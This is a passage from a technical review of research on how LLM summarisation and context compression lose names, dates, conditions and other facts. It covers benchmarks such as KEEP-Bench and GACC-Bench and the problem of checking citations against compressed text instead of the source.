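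Names can also disappear when a system compresses text into vectors instead of writing a readable summary. *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) studied xRAG, which replaces a passage with a single vector in the answering model's input. When Mistral-7B was prompted to reconstruct passages from their vectors, it recovered 28% of the names and other specific entities in passages from three question sets, and 25% in passages from the collection used to train xRAG. Using a separate vector for each sentence should have left more room for detail, but it lowered these figures to 19% and 12% because the model could not handle several vectors at once.

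The loss mattered most for questions that require connecting facts from different documents. On HotpotQA, Mistral-7B answered 66.4% of questions correctly from the full text, 29.7% from the vector, and 27.6% without any documents. The vector apparently conveyed a passage's general topic, which helped very little when the question was about a particular person or place. Łajewska and colleagues then trained a version on shorter pieces of text, and it preserved 2.7 times as many entities. A written summary can include a name word for word, so these percentages are not good estimates for ordinary summaries.

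Rewriting may do some damage even when it isn't meant to shorten the text. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) concluded from simulations that retrieval systems may work less well with Wikipedia content processed by a language model than with the original. This result concerns answers in general and doesn't isolate the effect of lost names.

### Results by type of fact

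The studies use different methods to measure how well facts survive summarization. Some count exact wording, while others compare a summary with an expert's or ask questions about it. A percentage from one study therefore can't be compared with a score from another, but comparisons within a study are safer.

| Type of fact | Material | Model that shortened or extracted | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
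| Dates and times | Ten long dialogues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% survived word for word; 62% when the instructions asked for them | Kyrkewood |
| Names | Ten long dialogues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% survived word for word | Kyrkewood |
| Events | Ten long dialogues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% survived word for word | Kyrkewood |
| Filing date | 100 court cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match score 0.97 | Dou and colleagues |
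| Judge's name | 100 court cases | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match score 0.80 | Dou and colleagues |
| Settlement details | 100 court cases, of which eight had settlement terms | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match scores 0.00 to 0.12 | Dou and colleagues |
| Decree dates | 40 court cases, extraction without a summary | GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 30B-A3B | Match scores 0.39 to 0.42 | Dou and colleagues |
| Drug measurements | List of 2,000, ratio 36.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 20 questions answered correctly | Zahn and Chana |
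| Drug measurements | Same kind of list, ratio 5 | Three Claude models and GPT-5.4 | 0 to 45% of questions answered correctly | Zahn and Chana |
| Project decisions, many with exact values | 88-turn conversation, three rounds of compaction | Claude | 46% kept correctly | Zahn and Chana |
| Numbers in text only | 1,000 financial reports | Claude 2.1 | 3.4% used | Cao and colleagues |
| Numbers in tables only | 1,000 financial reports | Claude 2.1 | 0.3% used | Cao and colleagues |
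| Numbers stated wrongly | Summaries of 20 financial reports per model | Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 | 4.0 to 6.5% of the numbers in the summaries | Cao and colleagues |
| Names and other entities | Short passages turned into vectors | xRAG with Mistral-7B | 12 to 28% recovered | Łajewska and colleagues |

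## Can instructions, larger budgets or stronger models prevent the loss?

Instructions, larger budgets and stronger models each reduce the loss, but none has eliminated it in tests where the summary is about a twentieth of its source's length. Kyrkewood's one-sentence instruction saved many dates, but dates are easy to recognise. A summariser told to keep important conditions still has to identify which sentences contain them.

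### A benchmark that checks the summary

Man, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KEEP-BENCH*, tested this kind of evidence by checking the shortened text itself, rather than the answers that a model gives from it. Their benchmark has 4,102 cases, each with a question and a set of documents averaging 3,063 tokens. The compressor sees the question. There are three kinds of case:

- In 900 cases, a name in the question has two possible readings. One question asks how many seats a party has in the body to which "a Prime Minister of Virelia" is responsible. The documents describe both a Republic of Virelia and a Federal State of Virelia, with different legislatures.
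- In 1,364 cases, a fact holds only under a stated condition. In one, a highland region has 45,000 species of wildlife according to a survey from the last century, and the documents explain that other surveys found different numbers.
- In 1,838 cases, the question has three or four valid answers, and at least one of them appears in only a single sentence. For a question about returning goods bought online, long passages cover the European Union, China and Japan, and one sentence covers Australia.

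The names in the first two groups are fictional, so a model can't fill gaps from its training data.

For each case, Man and colleagues listed the propositions that the question requires. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the shortened text established each one, and its judgements matched human ones in 279 of 300 sampled decisions. If $z_i$ is 1 when proposition $i$ survives and 0 when it doesn't, a case with $n$ propositions scores

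$$\text{All-Rec}=z_1\times z_2\times\dots\times z_n$$

A single missing proposition therefore reduces the score to 0. The Virelia question requires four:

1. The prime minister of the Republic is responsible to the Assembly.
2. The party has 175 seats in the Assembly.
3. The prime minister of the Federal State is responsible to the Congress.
4. The party has 210 seats in the Congress.

Here is how three invented summaries would score:

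| Summary | Propositions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| States all four facts | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Covers only the Republic | 1, 2 | 0 |
| Gives the party's seats in the Assembly and the Congress, but not which prime minister answers to which | 2, 4 | 0 |

The average score is 1/3, although eight of the twelve propositions survived. A summariser that independently kept each proposition 90% of the time would score only about 66% on cases with four propositions. A low score can therefore mean that many summaries each lost one fact. This all-or-nothing scoring suits cited answers, because one missing condition can mislead a reader even if the summary kept the other details.

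### Results

Man and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose language models and four dedicated compressors, which are built only to shorten text. The table shows the share of cases in which the shortened text kept every needed proposition.

| Compressor | Two readings | Stated condition | Single-sentence view | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.6% | 71.2% | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.8% | 70.0% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
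| Gemma-4-12B | 43.9% | 54.5% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.1% | 44.6% | 35.4% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.9% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 38.7% |
| BRIEF-Pro | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| EXIT | 3.0% | 4.5% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| RECOMP, extractive | 1.4% | 2.5% | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

In a third of cases, even the best model lost something needed to answer the question. The documents fit easily into every general-purpose model's context window, so the losses happened when the models selected what to include in their summaries.

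Models ranked differently depending on the kind of evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4-mini on names with two readings, but lower on single-sentence views in science questions (45.5% versus 60.3%). A developer who tested only one kind of evidence could pick the wrong compressor.

The dedicated compressors scored low partly because of the test's design. The general-purpose models received worked examples and instructions about the kind of evidence to protect, but the dedicated compressors did not. The two extractors also had to keep a fixed number of sentences, whereas EXIT normally keeps every sentence that scores above a threshold. For the Virelia question, the limit was four sentences, so choosing one irrelevant sentence could fail the case.

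The dedicated compressors also failed in different ways. Of the cases that both EXIT and BRIEF-Pro failed, EXIT kept incomplete evidence for more than one interpretation or view in 70%, while BRIEF-Pro, which writes summaries, kept evidence for only one in 62%. Keeping only one is worse for readers, because they can't tell from a fluent summary of one interpretation that there was another.

### Instructions and worked examples

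For cases with a stated condition, the instructions told the models to keep any condition the answer depended on. GPT-5.4-mini still dropped the condition in half of these cases, and Gemma-4-31B dropped it in 15%. Man and colleagues did not compare these instructions with a plain request for a summary, so their results don't show how much the instructions helped.

Worked examples raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 45.4% to 71.2% on conditions and from 40.8% to 57.6% on names with two readings, but by only about 3 points on single-sentence views. Its overall score, weighted by the number of cases, rose from about 53% to 67%. The smallest Gemma model did worse with examples on every kind of case, perhaps because it could not apply them to new material.

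Reasoning before writing had mixed effects. When Gemma-4-31B had the examples and could also reason first, it scored 3 to 5 points higher on single-sentence views, but 11 points lower on names with two readings and 6.5 points lower on conditions. Its summaries also became shorter, which may explain part of the decline. The two commercial models ran without reasoning throughout, so they may do better with it.

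### Longer summaries

Man and colleagues also halved and doubled the number of sentences that each compressor could use. These are the resulting scores over all cases, weighted by the size of each group:

| Compressor | Half the default limit | Default limit | Double the default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 48% | 67% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 39% | 49% |
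| EXIT | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 5% | 8% |

Extra space helped the capable models most. On names with two readings, Gemma-4-31B rose from 33.3% at the lowest limit to 71.4% at the highest, while the smallest Llama model scored 0% at every limit. BRIEF-Pro's score on conditions rose from 8.2% to 63.9%, but its score on names with two readings never reached 1%, which shows that a model can fail to identify what matters even when it has room to include it.

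Length also affects the comparison between the two leading models. At the default limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Gemma-4-31B on names with two readings, but its summaries averaged 225 tokens and Gemma's averaged 130. When the limit was doubled, Gemma scored 71.4% with 203 tokens, so it appears to use the space better.

Even at the double limit, Gemma's summaries were only about a fourteenth as long as their sources. These results don't rule out that summaries a third or half as long as their sources could keep nearly all the needed facts, while still saving a system a good deal of reading.

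### Larger models, and evidence that is far apart

Within each model family, larger models generally kept more facts. The Gemma models rose from 5.5% for the smallest to 25.0%, 53.8% and 66.8%, and the Qwen3 models rose from 19.8% at 4 billion parameters to 39.9% at 32 billion. Size was a poor predictor across families, since Gemma-4-12B scored 14 percentage points higher than Qwen3-32B.

Larger models also missed fewer propositions when they failed. In the 991 cases that all four Gemma models failed, the largest model missed exactly one proposition 61% of the time, compared with 16% for the smallest.

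The better summaries took more computation to write. Gemma-4-31B used about 2.6 times as much per case as Gemma-4-12B, for a gain of 13 points. Medium-sized models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, preserved the most evidence per unit of computation, but none preserved all of it in more than 25% of cases. A developer who uses a small summariser to save money is therefore likely to lose much of the evidence.

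*When Less is More* (2026) found the opposite effect of size when models of 0.6 to 90 billion parameters compressed passages into vectors and a separate model reconstructed the text. Some passages contained deliberately false facts, such as Einstein's birth in France. At a compression ratio of 16, the 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor preserved such facts in 82% of tests and the 90-billion-parameter one in 65%. Larger models more often replaced such details with more familiar ones, so a "white strawberry" could become a red one.

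Written summaries may not share this problem, because the summariser can copy the words. But the finding is a reason to be careful with surprising facts, such as the unusual settings that Claude replaced with defaults in Zahn and Chana's test. KEEP-Bench can't detect this error because its names are fictional, and a model has no learned default for a fact about the Virelian Congress.

The arrangement of the source matters too. Man and colleagues rearranged the passages for each reading in 400 cases with two readings and tested three small models. Complete preservation was 2.5 to 8.7 points lower when the two sets of passages were half a document apart than when they were adjacent. With the sets at opposite ends of the text, two models scored about 5 points lower than with adjacent sets, and Gemma-4-E4B scored 1 point higher. The reading that came first usually survived more often, by up to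 10.6 points. Search results can easily separate a claim from its qualification, so grouping related passages before summarising might help, if the system can tell which ones are related.

### Why correct answers can hide a loss

Most studies judge a compressor by whether a model still answers questions correctly from the shortened text. This test can miss lost facts because the model may answer from its training data instead, as GPT-5.5 probably did on some HotpotQA questions.

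A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a reading test called MultiRC, in which a model accepts or rejects several candidate answers to each question. A model that rejects every candidate scores 55.6% without reading anything.

Yao and colleagues found a clearer example with FEVER, a test in which a model judges whether a document supports or contradicts a claim. If a compressor deletes the evidence for a claim, the correct verdict becomes "not enough information", but ordinary scoring still counts the full document's verdict as correct. By that measure, selecting the sentences needed for one claim improved verdicts on other claims by 25.2 points over deleting sentences at random. When they scored the verdicts against what the remaining text supported, the advantage disappeared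 (−1.0 points, with a margin of error of about 3). In a cited answer, reaching a conclusion that the remaining text doesn't support could lead to the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues describe.

Summaries sometimes keep the correct answers but omit the details that distinguish them. One KEEP-Bench question asks for the county of a community called Lirion, in the state where the series *Midnight Spotlight* is set. The documents describe two series with that title, a drama set in Virelia and a documentary set in Nocturnia, and each state has its own Lirion. Gemma-4-31B's summary kept both states and both counties, so a model could give both correct answers from it. But it left out the words "drama" and "documentary", so the two series looked like one series with contradictory settings. Of the 16 compressors tested on this case, only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the distinction.

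Answer accuracy does reveal losses when a test blocks these routes. In a pilot with 200 of the fictional questions, Man and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it gave the answers for both readings. GPT-5.2 got 94.0% right from the original documents, 96.0% from shortened texts that kept all the evidence, and 11.5% from shortened texts that lost some. The last group included very poor summaries from weak models, so a typical loss may do less damage. Still, the result suggests shortening does little harm when the evidence survives.

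### One compressor can make different models look alike

If a compressor removes evidence, a stronger answering model may have little left to base its answer on. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 answering models the same 500 HotpotQA questions, first with the original paragraphs and then with extracts from a version of RECOMP trained on HotpotQA. Every model received the same extracts.

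The best model beat the worst by 31.8 percentage points with the original paragraphs, but by only 7.8 points with the extracts. The worst model had gained 23.8 points and the best had lost 0.2. Panthi and Abdelfattah call the share of the gap that remains the upgrade retention:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{gap with compressed text}}{\text{gap with original text}}=\frac{7.8}{31.8}\approx 25\%$$

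The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 0 to 38%, but even at the upper end most of the difference vanished. Fewer than half of the model pairs that differed significantly on the original text still differed significantly on the extracts.

The average score does not show how many responses changed in each direction. Across all models and questions, the extracts turned 19.1% of the responses from wrong to right. Of the responses that had been right with the original paragraphs, 35.7% became wrong. The study did not test why, but a likely explanation is that removing distracting text helps weak models, while strong models could already handle the distraction and mainly lose facts.

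Other compressors distorted the comparison less. EXIT raised the average score on the same questions by 1.7 points and retained 83.6% of the gap between models. A set of shared summaries, tested with nine models, raised the average by 13.6 points but retained 18.1% of the gap. The compressor that most improves the average can therefore also hide most of the benefit of a better model.

A company that upgrades its answering model but keeps its old compressor may see almost no improvement and wrongly conclude that the new model is no better. To find out whether it is better, the company would also have to test both models on the original documents. The models in the panel were mostly older or smaller ones, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

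### Knowing the question before shortening

In *Automatic Summarization System coupled with a Question-Answering System (QAAS)*, Torres-Moreno, St-Onge and colleagues (2009) measured how much knowing the question helps a summarizer. They used 308 questions in French, such as how far the Earth is from the Moon, and about 20,000 articles from the newspaper *Le Monde*. Their program, Cortex, summarized each article by copying its highest-scoring sentences. A general version scored sentences by measures such as how many of the article's frequent words they contained. A tailored version scored them by their similarity to the question, with synonyms added.

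| Share of sentences kept | Correct answers, general extracts | Correct answers, tailored extracts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 42 | 51 |
| 30% | 38 | 54 |
| 20% | 33 | 52 |
| 10% | 26 | 52 |

At the shortest length, general extracts lost almost half of the correct answers, while tailored extracts lost none. The question-answering program was weak, with only 50 correct answers from the full articles, and the tailored version also ranked its sentences a second time across all the articles. Even so, the difference between 26 correct answers with general extracts and 52 with tailored ones is too large to dismiss.

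Cortex normally ignored numbers when it scored sentences for a general summary. Torres-Moreno and colleagues switched this off for the question-answering tests because so many of the answers were numbers. Later work also looked at the loss of numbers.

Their examples also show that a passage can contain the right answer without supporting it. For the question of which hurricane devastated Central America in 1998, the program found "Mitch" in a sentence that gave no date, and evaluators counted the answer as unsupported. In 48 of the roughly 200 cases where the program found the reference answer in the full articles, the passage did not support it.

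### Knowing only the reader's goal

Often a system knows what the user is trying to do but not what they will ask. *GACC-Bench* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models in this situation. Each model received a goal, a length limit, and either a document or a record of an agent's work. It then wrote a summary without seeing the questions that another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would answer from it.

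One document is a study of how New York City took private property for public use before and after a 2005 Supreme Court ruling. One goal is to compare the city with national trends and with the responses of states and courts. Another is to understand the statistical evidence for a decline in the city's use of this power. A correct answer to one question under the second goal must give and interpret the coefficient and p-value for two separate periods, so a summary must keep several exact values.

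The benchmark has 281 source texts, 500 goals and 2,571 questions. With the full text, DeepSeek answered 99.4% of the questions correctly, and it got every question right for 96.8% of the goals. Without any text, it answered 6.5% correctly, so little of the score can come from its training alone.

When Liu and colleagues limited summaries to 10% of the source's length, GPT-6-Astra's summaries led to correct answers for 57.4% of questions, GPT-6.1-Sol's for 56.4% and Claude Opus 5.5's for 44.0%. At 5%, the figures fell to 42.4%, 42.9% and 28.9%.

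Each goal had about five questions, and the share of goals with every question right was much lower. At the 10% limit, it was 14.8% for both GPT models and 9.2% for Opus, so a reader who asked every question for a goal would usually get at least one wrong or missing answer. Results also varied widely by source. GPT-6-Astra's summaries fully supported 31% of goals for texts from LongBench-v2, a general collection of long documents, but only 1% for transcripts of public meetings.

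To measure the effect of the goal, Liu and colleagues used 62 texts with two goals each. They told the summariser the right goal, no goal, or the other goal for the same text. These are the shares of questions answered correctly at the 10% limit:

| Summariser | Other goal | No goal | Right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20.1% | 27.2% | 57.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 22.6% | 26.4% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.6% | 25.7% | 47.5% |
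| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.1% | 21.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.5% | 25.7% | 42.6% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 10.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

The right goal added between 17 and 30 points. For GPT-6.1-Sol, it helped far more than extra length did. A 5% summary with the right goal scored 41.3%, while a 10% summary with no goal scored 27.2%. Describing the user's purpose apparently gives much of the benefit of providing a question.

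The benchmark's construction probably exaggerates this effect. Liu and colleagues wrote each goal from a group of questions, then removed overlapping goals and any questions that didn't fit their goal. A real user's goal would be vaguer, and real questions would stray from it. The length limit also affected the scores. Liu and colleagues cut off any summary that exceeded it, so a model could choose the right facts and still lose the ones at the end.

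### Follow-up questions

Knowing the question helps, but a summary tailored to one question may fail on the next. All six models in the table did worse when given the wrong goal than when given no goal.

Yao and colleagues tested whether sentences extracted for one question also help answer later ones. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna read a MultiRC paragraph and one question, and judged which sentences the question required. The extracts kept a quarter of the text. They raised accuracy on that question by 11.4 points compared with deleting sentences at random, but made no detectable difference on later questions about the same paragraph (−0.4 points).

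One paragraph describes the life of the poet Pushkin. The first question was whether he was a published and recognised author, and the extract kept the two sentences that answer it. The next question was what happened to him in 1820, but the extract omitted both sentences about that year. Across all the paragraphs, later questions gained an average of 4.3 points when they shared evidence with the first question and lost an average of 2.9 points when they did not.

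LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words without considering the question, beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points on later MultiRC questions when both methods shortened the text to the same length. It removes words such as "the" and "of" first, so it kept 48% of the meaningful words in the evidence, compared with 26% for random sentence deletion. Summaries written by two language models did not match LLMLingua-2.

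Yao and colleagues didn't find that advantage in records of customer-service agents, whose later steps require exact identifiers. Selecting sentences for the current question beat random deletion, but LLMLingua-2 showed no detectable gain. Deleting words may be particularly risky for names and codes, which are useless if any part is missing.

A stronger model can't fully prevent the loss. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a summary written before a question arrives cannot depend on that question. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what a session will need. A stronger model may predict better, but a user can always ask about something it didn't predict.

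The alternative is to keep the source and return to it. A system could write a new summary for every question, although each one would require more processing. ReadAgent, described in *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), summarises each page of a long document in advance and looks up the original pages it needs when a question arrives. TierMem also reopens the text behind a summary.

But an agent has little reason to look for text if it doesn't know the text was removed, as *Wait...what was I doing?* argues. The coding agent Pi therefore begins each shortened context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. A similar notice on a page summary would at least tell the answering model that the original page might contain more.

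### Structured notes

Another possible remedy is to list facts and requirements explicitly instead of describing them in prose. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, tried this on five short cases, including instructions for a data-cleaning program and a conversation about a trip to Lisbon. They define a commitment as anything whose loss could make a later response wrong, such as an exact number or a rejected option. They marked 12 to 15 commitments in each case, wrote five shortened versions by hand and counted the commitments that remained.

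| Format | Average length in tokens | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 90 | – |
| Free prose | 28 | 61% |
| Structured prose | 66 | 100% |
| Compact notation | 71 | 100% |
| Very compact notation | 51 | 94% |
| JSON, a standard data format | 119 | 100% |

In the Lisbon example, a typical prose summary included the traveller's budget and interest in bookshops but left out that they did not want a rental car or much nightlife. Such an omission is easier to spot in a list with a separate entry for each constraint.

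However, the free prose was less than half as long as the structured prose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The free prose kept more commitments per token. The structured prose was only about a quarter shorter than the original, and the JSON version was longer than the original. Trukhina and Vashkelis also chose the commitments, wrote the summaries and did the scoring, so they knew what each version had to contain. They acknowledge this problem and propose having a separate model try to recover the commitments from each version. A fair test would also hold length constant and have models write the notes.

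### Models not yet tested

Neither large benchmark includes the strongest current models. Man and colleagues tested only two commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but not GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Newer models will probably do better. At the 10% limit, 43.2% of GACC-Bench questions were answered correctly with summaries by GPT-5.6-Sol, and 56.4% with summaries by the newer GPT-6.1-Sol. The share of goals with every question answered correctly rose from 5.2% to 14.8%, but for the other 85% of goals, the summary still failed to support at least one question.

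## Should a citation be checked against the summary or the source?

An evaluator should check a citation against the source, because that is the document the answer names and the reader will open. A check against the summary shows only whether the answering model kept to what it read. Suppose that a summary of the council's minutes wrongly gives the cost of the flood barriers as £24 million instead of £2.4 million:

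| Statement in the answer | Does the summary support it? | Do the minutes support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved £24 million. | yes | no |
| The council approved £2.4 million. | no | yes |
| The council approved money for flood barriers. | yes | yes |

A check against the summary accepts the false amount and rejects the true one, which the model might have learned in training. The check is still useful for testing the answering model alone, since it doesn't count the compressor's mistakes against that model. But an evaluator can run it by accident by treating the summaries as the cited documents.

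Mody scored the same answers both ways to see how far the two checks disagree.

### Tracing a summary back to source sentences

The study used 944 questions from ASQA, each with five Wikipedia passages, and 976 questions from QASPER, which asks about research papers on language processing. The papers averaged 4,672 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each question from the full text and from five shortened versions:

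- Reranked text contains the parts that a relevance model scored highest.
- Extracts contain the sentences whose meaning is closest to the question, according to a small model that turns text into vectors.
- Merged extracts combine near-identical sentences and cite the sources of all of them.
- RECOMP summaries come from the version of RECOMP trained on Natural Questions.
- LLMLingua-2 text is the original with individual words deleted.

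Mody limited summaries to a half, a quarter, a tenth or a twentieth of the original length, and made the main comparison at a quarter. At that limit, RECOMP's summaries were only about 8% of the original length on ASQA and under 2% on QASPER, where it reduced the average paper to about 60 tokens and produced no summary for 131 questions.

Qwen received each text in numbered pieces and cited the numbers. The extracts and reranked text carried identifiers, so a program could look up the source of each piece. The RECOMP and LLMLingua-2 texts carried none, so Mody tried to recover the links afterwards:

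1. A program compares the cited piece with the source sentences and picks the ten with the most similar wording.
2. DeBERTa, a small entailment model, reads each of these sentences separately and judges whether it establishes everything in the piece.
3. The program keeps the sentences that pass, and they replace the piece as the cited text.
4. DeBERTa judges whether this text supports the statement in the answer, and the program calculates citation precision as in ALCE.

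If $u$ is the cited piece and $T(u)$ is the set of ten candidates, the recovered source is

$$S(u)=\{\,s\in T(u) : P(s \text{ entails } u)\ge 0.5\,\}$$

When no sentence passes, $S(u)$ is empty and the citation scores 0, even if the statement is true and the source supports it.

### Attribution laundering

These are the precision scores at the quarter-length limit. "Text read" means the text that Qwen received.

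| Text given to Qwen | ASQA, against text read | ASQA, against source | QASPER, against text read | QASPER, against source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reranked text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Extracts | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Merged extracts | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RECOMP summaries | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| LLMLingua-2 text | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

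On ASQA, the RECOMP citations scored 0.86 when checked against the summaries and 0.12 when checked against the source. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.71 to 0.77, so sampling error can't explain it.

Mody calls the problem "attribution laundering", meaning that an evaluator treats agreement with text a compressor wrote as evidence that the original source supports the answer. In one example, Qwen was asked how many state parks Virginia has. It answered 34 and cited Document 1, which reads "Virginia has 34 state parks and 17 state forests". The citation gets full marks when checked against Document 1, but Document 1 is RECOMP's summary, and nothing connects it to a page that a reader could open.

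In another example, Qwen answered that the retrieved documents did not mention the man who had killed certain people, and cited a summary containing the same claim. An evaluator can confirm this only by reading all the documents, because no single sentence can show that a name is missing from the rest.

Mody acknowledges that neither example shows that the answer was wrong. The original passage may well have said that Virginia had 34 state parks. But the citation would have received the same marks if the passage had given a different number.

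### Shorter text and citation precision

The fall from 0.86 to 0.12 exaggerates how much summarising harmed the citations. Qwen scored only 0.51 when it read and cited the full passages, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.12 is a fairer measure of the loss. Either Qwen often cited the wrong passage, or DeBERTa often missed support that was there. The 0.86 is inflated because RECOMP gave Qwen only a few lines of text, so Qwen could do little but repeat them and had few wrong pieces to cite.

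Shortening alone did not lower citation precision on ASQA. Extracts scored 0.49, which was not significantly different from the full passages, and reranked text scored 0.69. The reranked text was a fifth of the original length, so Qwen probably received only one of the five passages most of the time and could not cite the wrong one. Reranking did not help on QASPER, where it lowered precision from 0.48 to 0.39.

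What extracts lost was correct answers. The table shows the share of ASQA's expected short answers that Qwen's responses contained at each length.

| Text given to Qwen | Share of original length | Expected answers included | Precision against source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 100% | 34% | 0.51 |
| Extracts | 51% | 32% | 0.43 |
| Extracts | 26% | 26% | 0.49 |
| Extracts | 11% | 19% | 0.49 |
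| Extracts | 6% | 15% | 0.42 |
| RECOMP summaries | 8% | 29% | 0.12 |
| RECOMP summaries | 5% | 28% | 0.17 |

Extracts a tenth as long as the source lose nearly half of the expected answers, yet their citation scores are almost as high as the source's, so the scores alone are misleading. Some of the loss may come from the dangling references that *Relevant but Incomplete* describes, but a short extract can also omit the sentence with the answer.

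At about a twentieth of the original length, RECOMP's summaries led to nearly twice as many expected answers as extracts did. This is the study's strongest evidence for summaries. A summary can combine facts from several sentences, while an extractor has to keep or drop each sentence whole. RECOMP may have had an advantage on ASQA because its questions resemble the search queries RECOMP was trained on. Some of the answers may also have come from Qwen's or RECOMP's training data.

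Shorter extracts were also better focused on the evidence. QASPER's annotators had marked the paragraphs containing the evidence for each answer, and Mody compared these with the paragraphs that the extracts came from. The F1 score, which falls if the extractor misses a marked paragraph or includes an unmarked one, rose from 0.09 for the longest extracts to 0.18 for the shortest. Even the shortest extracts matched the annotators' choices poorly, but this measure doesn't depend on DeBERTa's judgement.

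### An earlier test with Self-RAG

Li, Peng and Chen (2026) asked a similar question in *Efficiency vs. Verifiability in Evidence-Aware RAG*. According to Mody, they tested Self-RAG, a model trained to judge whether retrieved passages support what it writes, on ASQA questions. They shortened its input with LLMLingua-2 or by keeping only the beginning. Citation quality fell more sharply than answer quality. They also explored a hierarchical method for choosing which evidence to keep.

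Mody's figures for LLMLingua-2 agree with this, though Mody did not try to trace the source. As the text shrank from half of its original length to about a twentieth, precision against the text that Qwen read fell by 72% (from 0.58 to 0.16), and the share of expected answers fell by 60% (from 30% to 12%). With extracts, precision hardly changed, while more than half of the answers disappeared.

Deleting words damages the sentences that a citation relies on, whereas an extractor keeps or removes whole sentences. That would explain the difference between LLMLingua-2 and extracts, but not why citations also got worse when Li, Peng and Chen cut off the end of the text. Self-RAG may respond to missing passages differently from Qwen.

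### Merging repeated sentences

Mody's own method tries to save space without losing links. It is called extract-cluster-rewrite, although it doesn't rewrite anything. A program ranks the source sentences by relevance and groups those that use mostly the same words. From each group it keeps the most relevant sentence, word for word, and attaches the identifiers of all the others. The measure of similarity is the number of words that two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in the two together:

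$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The program merges sentences that score at least 0.5. It has a safeguard against merging a statement with its negation, but Mody describes none for numbers. Take two invented news reports:

> The council approved £2.4 million for flood barriers.

> The council approved £2.5 million for flood barriers.

These sentences share seven of their nine distinct words, so they score 0.78. The program would keep one of them and cite both reports for it, which would hide the disagreement and create a false citation. The two-way entailment test in Guan's CAMS would prevent this merge.

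Merging significantly improved precision over ordinary extracts in only one of eight comparisons, raising it from 0.35 to 0.42 on QASPER at half the original length. Repetition may have been rare in the shorter texts, where the extractor had already dropped most of the source.

### Broken links or missing facts

A precision of 0.12 against the source could mean that the sources don't support most of the answers, or that the tracing method failed to find the support. Several of Mody's figures suggest that the tracing method is a large part of the explanation.

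The method found a source sentence for only 41% of the pieces in RECOMP's ASQA summaries, so every citation to the other 59% automatically scored 0. In a small hand check on other question sets, Xu and colleagues rated at least 67% of RECOMP's summaries fully faithful, so many of the unmatched pieces probably did have a source.

One reason is that a single source sentence had to support the whole piece. If the passage about Virginia gave the number of state parks in one sentence and the number of state forests in another, neither would support the summary's sentence about both. The citation would score 0 even though the summary was accurate and the answer mentioned only the parks. Combining facts is one of the main things a summary does, so this rule penalises RECOMP for ordinary summarising.

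Other studies also suggest that single sentences are too small a unit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with 8 to 120 billion parameters and found that citations worked best when they pointed to whole paragraphs. Forcing them to cite individual sentences made attribution worse, because it separated evidence from the text needed to connect it with a claim. *SURE-RAG* (2026) checked answers to HotpotQA questions by judging how each passage related to a claim, then combining these judgements with measures of uncertainty to reach one verdict on the answer. This clearly beat simpler ways of pooling verdicts on separate passages, and did about as well as a model that read the evidence as one text.

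Missing links can't account for the whole gap. If a source sentence establishes a summary sentence, and the summary sentence establishes a statement in the answer, then the source sentence must establish that statement too. Links existed for 41% of the pieces, and the summaries supported 86% of the citations. If Qwen cited linked and unlinked pieces equally often, precision against the source should have been about

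$$0.41\times0.86\approx0.35$$

The measured value was 0.12, so DeBERTa's judgements must often have been inconsistent. In each case it must have accepted a wrong link, accepted a statement the summary did not support, or rejected a statement the source did support. On this rough estimate, missing links explain about 0.51 of the 0.74 gap and inconsistent judgements explain the other 0.23.

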